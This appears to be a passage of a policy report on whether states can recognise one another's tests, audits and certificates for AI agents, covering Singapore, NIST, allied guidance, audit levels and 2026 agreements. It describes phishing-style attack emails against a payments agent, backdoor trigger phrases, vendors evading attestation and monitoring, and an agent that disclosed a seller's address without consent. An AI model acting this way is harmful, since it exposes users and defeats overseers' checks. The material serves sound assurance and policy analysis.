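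On the same day, IMDA published a guide to testing agents in four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting the agent. Testers should examine everything the agent did during a task as well as the final result. Ng described an agent that handled an online sale, gave the seller's home address to the buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A tester who checked only whether the sale went through would have missed this.

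The guide draws on the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government-backed testing programme. The AI Verify Foundation reported that outside testers had examined 30 applications there, from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories. This gives the guide some practical basis, although 30 applications are few for 14 sectors.

No foreign government appears to have agreed to accept results from Singapore's accredited firms. But the programme could fit an agreement like the one between the EU and the United States, because another government could accept the firms as testers while keeping its own requirements for agents. Applicants must commit to doing business in Singapore, which may be an obstacle because it would discourage good laboratories abroad that have no customers there.

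A common test method would help more. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmark tests of generative AI and for red teaming. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare. More than 35 national standards bodies, including those of China and the United States, were due to attend the meeting that discussed it.

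If such a standard is adopted, accreditation bodies could check laboratories against it, and other countries could then accept test results for agents in the same way they accept ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The laboratories would follow similar procedures, but some would still be better than others at inventing attacks.

### American standards and allied advice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026. NIST will produce voluntary guidelines to support standards written by industry, encourage common protocols that let agents work together, and research agents' identity and security.

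The identity research matters for payments because a bank that receives a payment request from an agent needs to know which agent sent it and on whose authority. With a common method for proving this, banks in several countries could refuse requests from impostors. The method would not help if a false invoice had misled the genuine agent.

NIST also plans security evaluations that would help consumers compare products. But the initiative has no certificate, and NIST doesn't accredit testers under it. To inform voluntary guidelines, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, asked companies and researchers for evidence on agent security by March. The law firm Pillsbury sees NIST's recent actions as a sign of greater federal attention to security controls for agents. If federal agencies later required a security test from their suppliers, a foreign vendor would have a stronger reason to ask whether those agencies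 would accept a test from its own country.

NIST wants the initiative to help in "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Other countries can still use any good technical standards it produces, but they will check carefully whose products the standards favour.

Six allied security agencies published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* lists recommendations such as test attacks, checks on third-party components, gradual deployment and human approval. The guidance is joint advice rather than a commitment between states, although the database classes it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement".

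The guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) has no pass mark or certificate, and nobody checks whether a company follows it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition lists the Centre and America's National Security Agency among its authors. Both help to run Common Criteria schemes, so they have experience of certification. They may think it is too early to certify agents, which would be consistent with their advice to keep agents away from sensitive work.

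### Outside auditors for six American companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September and set the first deadlines with his AI task force on 3 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing the deadline, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding.

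The companies have until the end of January to set minimum standards for their internal controls, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. They may therefore hire auditors a month before those standards exist. An auditor can usefully start by learning how a company works, but its first report will be hard to compare with another auditor's unless both use the same criteria.

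Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the plans also include reviews by company boards, with a deadline in January. The announced dates do not establish how much the auditors will see, how long they will work or what they will publish, and they do not commit any foreign government to accept the results.

These audits would provide only indirect evidence about the payments agent. If its vendor uses a model from one of the six companies, an auditor may examine how that company tests and protects the model. The auditor would not normally examine the vendor's software, its connection to the bank or the limits a customer sets.

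### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI. The auditors could use it to report how deeply they had looked. Brundage leads the work at AVERI, an American non-profit that promotes such audits. Some contributors work for companies that could gain from the audits, including AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions.

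| Level | Usual length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The system from outside, in several versions, with some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or longer | Parts of the system's inner workings, internal records, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
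| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant decisions and any area of concern | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The hardware, software and organisation, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

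As with the Common Criteria's evaluation assurance levels (EALs), a higher level on this scale means that the examiners see more and do more work. Neither scale measures the security of what they examine. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. An advertisement that mentioned only "AAL-3" would leave out the auditor's conclusion.

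EALs and AALs differ mainly in whom the examiners distrust. At higher EALs, evaluators test the product against more capable outside attackers, while at higher AALs, auditors rely less on the developer and look harder for deception by it. At AAL-1 they mostly accept what the developer tells them, whereas at AAL-4 they would assume it might run hidden systems and tamper with the evidence.

An EAL also applies to one version of a product, while an AAL audit covers more of the whole company at higher levels. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when important assumptions no longer hold. At AAL-3, for instance, a major change would make a certification invalid even before its expiry date.

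The AAL proposal would also make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, and an oversight body would receive the full report. The Common Criteria has no such rule on payment, even at its highest level. These safeguards would make an audit more credible abroad, but a foreign government would still have to decide whether to trust the oversight body.

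AALs would not replace a test of the payments agent, because even a perfect audit of the model's developer could miss a weakness that the agent's vendor introduced. A foreign authority could use the audit to decide how much to trust the developer's own figures, and then test the complete agent separately.

### Early signs of certificate inflation

Certificate inflation is already possible. A vendor could show buyers three badges (an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate and a registry entry with the AIUC-1 mark) even though its agent had gone through only one programme of attack tests.

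BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises audits of operational controls for AIUC-1 and lists BSI's three accreditations as a reason to choose the company. Those accreditations cover its work on ISO/IEC 42001. They are fair evidence that BSI knows how to audit an organisation, but they do not mean that a national accreditation body has approved its AIUC-1 audits. A hurried buyer could easily miss this, much as shops could miss the difference between an "evaluated" payment terminal and a certified one.

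The names of the levels may cause similar confusion. Brundage and colleagues discovered late in their work that someone else had already used the term "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning. The abbreviation AAL is also already used to grade how securely people log in to computer systems, so a company could honestly advertise an "AAL-2" product that had nothing to do with an AI audit.

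There is no evidence yet that the new schemes have lowered their standards, partly because they are young and publish few comparable results. Researchers could compare Common Criteria certificates with vulnerability records because each certificate names a product and version. To do the same for agents, they would need to know the version and permissions tested, the number and types of attacks, and the attacks' success rate. AIUC could publish these details after each quarterly test. Without them, buyers can follow Zeltser's advice to request the latest retest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

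In the table, "None known" means that no foreign government has publicly agreed to accept the result. None of the schemes replaces the assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk uses.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who assesses | How often | What the holder gets | Official acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One agent and the vendor's controls | AIUC and auditors it accredits | Audit every year, tests every quarter | Certificate | None known; private buyers may accept it |
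| STAR registry mark | Possession of an AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC and its auditors | As for AIUC-1 | Mark on a registry entry | None known; private buyers may accept it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Accredited certification bodies | Every three years, with yearly checks | Certificate | Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work; buyers decide for themselves |
| Singapore's tester accreditation | A testing firm's competence | AI Verify Foundation | Every year | Accreditation for stated kinds of test | None known |
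| Singapore's guide to testing agents | One agent | The company or a tester it hires | Before release, then continuing | Test results, no certificate | Anyone may use it |
| NIST's agent initiative | No individual product or company | Nobody | Not applicable | Voluntary guidelines | Anyone may use them |
| Six-agency guidance | No individual product or company | Nobody | Not applicable | Advice | Five countries issued it together, but none promised to accept tests |
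| US company audits | Six companies' monitoring of model safety | Auditors the companies hire | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | None known |
| AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | A leading AI developer and its systems | Outside auditors | From a single audit to continuous checks | Audit report with a stated level | None known |

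## Rivalry between states and the limits of recognition

In *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik: Trust, Alliances, and Potential Betrayal*, Kallberg (2012) argued that the growing militarisation of cyberspace made it harder for the Common Criteria to become a global standard. A government that accepts a foreign certificate relies on another state's honesty, and by 2012 many states were preparing to attack each other's networks. A certifier that knew of a flaw in a certified firewall could keep quiet about it and use it years later against a former ally.

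If this danger strongly influenced governments, we would expect rival states to have stayed out of the CCRA and members to have refused each other's certificates after a dispute. The main rivals of the United States did stay out, but no member appears to have publicly refused another's certificates because of a dispute.

### Rivals inside and outside the CCRA

China and Russia have never joined, although both have adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard. Membership would have been awkward for them. Even as a consuming member, China would have had to agree to accept certificates from a scheme that the NSA helps to run. To issue certificates of its own, it would also have had to let foreign experts, some of them from intelligence agencies, watch its certification body at work. Any existing member could have blocked China's admission.

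Some of the countries that did join are rivals. Turkey, which issues certificates under the arrangement, does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus as a state, yet Cyprus became a member in August 2025. Every existing member has to agree to a new one, so Turkey must at least have raised no objection. India and Pakistan both remained members after they attacked each other with missiles and aircraft in May 2025, though Pakistan only accepts certificates and does not issue any.

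In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency had spied on allied governments and worked to weaken commercial encryption. That conduct is the closest example of the betrayal in Kallberg's subtitle. The members still ratified a new text of the CCRA in September 2014. It narrowed what they had to recognise, but they had begun planning that change in 2012, before the leaks.

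This record is weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because membership requires so little. Pakistan has no duty to buy an Indian firewall, and an official who distrusts a certificate can choose another supplier without giving a reason. Governments that feared a particular country acted through their own testing and supplier rules and left the CCRA alone. Kallberg was right that rivalry would keep the Common Criteria from becoming fully global, but rivalry did not break up the existing group, probably because no member had risked much by recognizing the others' certificates.

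### What a rival could learn from testing an agent

An evaluator can attack the payments agent with malicious emails through an ordinary customer account, but deeper evaluation requires more access. At the second of the proposed AI Assurance Levels, auditors examine parts of a system's inner workings, and at higher levels they can examine almost anything. This may bring them close to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A thief who steals the weights can run the model the same day, without first having to build and sell a product, as a thief who steals a firewall's source code must.

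Governments increasingly treat such models, and the chips they run on, as strategic assets. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A government that restricts even rented computing power is unlikely to let a Chinese laboratory examine the inside of an American model. China would have similar reasons to keep American auditors away from Chinese models.

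Test results are sensitive too. If a laboratory reports that 3 of 300 attack emails succeeded, its files contain three emails that work. If one of them fools the agent once in twenty attempts, sending it once to each of 2,000 customers would produce about 100 false payments. The maker of a firewall can usually repair a flaw once it learns of it, but a vendor that trains its model to resist one email may find that a slightly different one still succeeds.

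The laboratory could limit these emails to a few trusted governments, but allies as well as rivals probably have intelligence services that would like to read foreign invoices.

### A foreign vendor that changes its agent

The customer of a hosted agent sees only its answers and actions, and cannot check whether the software behind them is the version that a laboratory tested. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined how well outsiders could control AI systems that someone else runs. It rated twenty methods for monitoring such systems, verifying what they do, or enforcing limits on them. Fifteen of these methods rely on technology already in commercial use.

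The mechanisms work much less well when the company running the model is itself the adversary. It might claim to run one model while running another, or tamper with attestation, a technical proof of which software a machine is running. Ansari found none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a state with strong technical capabilities that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked the technical readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but did not check how well they resist a hostile state.

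A customer of the payments agent therefore probably could not detect a change of model if a capable government helped the vendor hide it. The customer could avoid this problem by running the certified version on its own servers. A vendor can easily offer this if anyone can already download its model, but a vendor with a secret model will be reluctant, and its government may forbid it. Foreign customers will therefore find it harder to know what they are using the more closely a state guards its models.

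Running the agent locally does not remove every danger, because a vendor could have trained the model to misbehave when it reads a particular phrase. Limits at the customer's own bank would still block forbidden payments, but they would not stop a hosted agent from passing the customer's invoices to a foreign government.

### The agreements of 2026

During 2026 governments formed or renewed several groups that deal with AI. The table lists five of them.

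| Agreement or group | Date | Participants | Bearing on tests of AI | Promise to recognise certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN telecommunications agency's focus group | July | Experts convened by the agency | Early work towards standards for agents | None reported |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July | 29 founding countries | General aims for safe and fair AI | None reported |
| UK-Canada partnership | October | Two governments | Compatible standards, possibly coordinated evaluations | None; it mentions recognition of security practices |
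| Paris Call | November | Nine states and nine companies | A common framework for evaluation | None |
| San Francisco Declaration | November | The United States and nine partners | Protection of technology and supply chains | None reported |

A promise to recognise government certificates for agents would have little effect now, because no government appears to issue any. But the participants could have promised to accept one another's test results or laboratories, or to negotiate on doing so, as the EU and the United States did for cybersecurity. None of the five groups seems to have made either promise.

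The United Kingdom and Canada came closest to mutual recognition. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they agreed to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Both countries could accept a practice, such as testing every new version before release, and still disagree about whether a particular vendor's tests were good enough.

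The United Kingdom and Canada also plan to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Most pairs of countries lack such a channel for sharing successful attacks. The two are also considering staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would let each see how the other's testers work. If two such close partners are still discussing only practices, governments that trust each other less are unlikely to accept foreign certificates for agents soon.

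More governments joined the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which covers testing in more detail. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the states that signed on 9 November were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

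The signatories want a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, with shared standards, tools and methods. They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include attack methods and the results of stress tests. This would make it much easier for a Japanese official to compare a Canadian result with a French one, though the official could still ignore both. Each signatory can also decide which findings are too sensitive to publish, and will probably withhold successful attacks first.

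The companies promised to support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them decline in many cases. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Josh Scott, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. All four can still sign it.

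Six days later, the United States signed a different kind of agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (The Hitavada, *Ahead of QUAD*, 2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the chips, minerals, energy and infrastructure that AI depends on. The signatories will identify sensitive technologies and jointly protect them. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort to prevent unauthorised transfer or misuse of such technologies.

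China is the main concern. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says the partners will look for critical infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind the initiative, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign soon afterwards. The declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

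At least nine of the declaration's ten signatories belong to the CCRA, so they already accept one another's certificates for firewalls within its limits. Recognition for agents could build on their political ties. But the group exists to keep technology from leaking, so it has little reason to give foreign laboratories more access to that technology. Of the ten, only Japan and the United Kingdom also signed the Paris Call. The United States, home to many of the leading vendors, did not, so it has no part in the Paris plan for comparable evaluations.

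The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, offers the widest forum. On 9 July it launched a focus group on AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). The group will develop frameworks for identifying agents, holding them to account and keeping them under control. A focus group gathers experts before the agency writes a formal standard, so its work is several steps away from producing a test, let alone getting countries to recognise one. It could still be useful, because countries that will never accept each other's certificates can agree on how an agent should identify itself to a bank.

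### China's position

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the declaration's signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and politicising the AI supply chain. China is not a neutral critic, since it has restricted foreign security products for years. But the complaint about exclusivity is fair against any system that admits countries for their alliances rather than the quality of their laboratories.

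China has meanwhile been building its own institutions, several of which Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Two months earlier, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued policy guidance on how companies should develop and use agents. Neither the agreement nor the guidance is reported to provide for accepting foreign tests, and existing Chinese law requires network equipment to be tested or certified by Chinese institutions.

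The same study contains the most direct proposal for mutual recognition from the Chinese side. It appeared through the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and the study's three leaders work at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Cambridge. Its many contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the British standards company BSI. Qiao and colleagues recommend that countries first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". They also suggest looking for links between audits and certificates in different countries.

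The contributors do not speak for the Chinese government, and the word "explore" is not a commitment. Still, the sequence is sensible and close to what the United States and its partners have been doing in their joint tests. China is not a member of the network that runs those tests, but the two sides meet in international standards bodies, where they could develop a shared test method for agents without having to trust each other's laboratories.

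### What the country comparison measures

Qiao and colleagues also compared how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI at the end of August 2026. They graded each country from S (the best) to D on 22 indicators, using public documents, and treated S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows the indicators most relevant to recognition.

| Indicator | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
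|---|---:|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | More than half |
| Independent verification and continuing review | More than 40% |
| Test attacks, evaluation of whole systems and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Agents' permissions, responsibility and traceability | About one-third |
| Recognition of certificates, disputes and enforcement abroad | Fewer than 30% |

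The last row means that at most seven of the 24 countries reached the upper grades. A country's grade does not show whether it recognises foreign AI certificates, because the indicator combines recognition with joint investigations, complaints and rulings against foreign companies.

A country can earn an A without any recognition agreement. It needs to have cooperated with another country on an investigation, ruled on a foreign AI provider, and either accepted complaints from abroad or reviewed foreign services before they enter its market. A country whose only arrangements are an international accreditation agreement and a cooperation agreement on AI gets a D. The accreditation agreements also cover many standards besides those for AI.

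The low figure is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement across borders than of weak recognition. Enforcement still matters, because if a foreign vendor lied to its laboratory, the customer's government would need some way to investigate and punish the vendor, and most of these countries seem to lack one. The figure for test attacks and system evaluation is more directly useful, because a country that cannot test agents well has little basis for judging a foreign laboratory and nothing to offer in return for recognition.

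Even these figures are rough. The researchers chose the 24 countries partly because those countries publish enough information, and 13 of them are rich. A country that does its testing in secret would score badly. The grades describe whole countries, so they cannot show whether any single laboratory is good at attacking an agent.

### Four possible policies

Governments could recognise assurance only among allies, as SOG-IS did for smart cards. A small group that already exchanges intelligence could share successful attacks without publishing them. Its members could also inspect one another's laboratories and settle disputes politically. The UK-Canada partnership might grow into such a group, perhaps with Australia and Japan.

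But a friendly government may have poor testers, and a skilled laboratory may be in a country outside the group, as Japanese smart-card evaluators found under SOG-IS. Alliances also change. European officials trust the United States less since its attempt to annex Greenland, and a certificate system that depended on that trust would have suffered too. Countries outside the group would fare worst. If China formed its own group, a bank in Indonesia comparing an American agent with a Chinese one would have two certificates based on different tests and no easy way to tell which agent was safer.

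*Open technical recognition with security exceptions* would admit any country whose laboratories proved their skill, for example by finding planted weaknesses in a test agent. Members would recognise only results that others could check. A Chinese laboratory might report that the payments agent's software blocks every payment to an unapproved account. A Dutch laboratory could repeat that test within days, so the Dutch authorities would need little trust in China. Each state would keep its own rules for sensitive uses such as defence networks. The CCRA's mixed membership suggests that even countries in conflict can remain in an agreement with such limited obligations.

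The exceptions could easily cover more cases than the agreement itself. An agent that reads a company's email and moves its money can look like a security risk in almost any business, and governments have used broader excuses when the risk was smaller. Members could limit the exceptions by tying each one to a stated use, as SOG-IS did in 1999, and by explaining each refusal to the exporting country. They could not fix the weakness that Ansari identifies, because even an honest test could not show what a hostile state might later make the vendor do.

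*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions rather than companies or products. A new International AI Organization would judge whether each country supervises AI to an agreed standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them specialised chips. The proposal borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. American aviation authorities similarly assess how well foreign governments supervise their airlines, and limit the services of airlines from countries that fall short.

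Assessing a country's regulator suits products that change quickly, because a regulator's competence lasts longer than a version of an agent. Foreign inspectors would examine the regulator's work and might never need to see a model's weights. The threat of losing trade would also give countries a strong reason to supervise their companies, which no current agreement on AI provides.

The countries that matter most might fail the assessment or refuse to undergo it. The United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments, so it could fail a test of its legal supervision even if its companies were careful. An organisation that certified only one of China and the United States would probably lose the other's support at once. Strong supervision also carries a risk, because a government with enough power over its AI companies to enforce safety rules can also order them to spy.

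The remaining choice is *no recognition*, with each government relying on its own tests. This is defensible because institutes have marked the same records of an agent's behaviour differently, and nobody has yet shown which foreign laboratories are good at attacking agents. Repeated testing also finds more weaknesses. If two laboratories work independently and each has a 40% chance of discovering a particular weakness, at least one of them will find it 64% of the time. Under recognition, the second laboratory would not test the system. Separate testing also forces each country to train its own experts.

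When states do not recognize each other's tests, the harm falls mainly on small countries and on small vendors, which may end up selling only at home. If five countries test an agent one after another and each takes two months, a vendor that replaces its model every three months will have replaced it three times before the last country finishes. A country without skilled testers cannot rely on its own testing. Its companies will buy foreign agents anyway, and its officials will read whatever foreign test results they can find, without the inspections or shared methods that would help them decide which results to believe.
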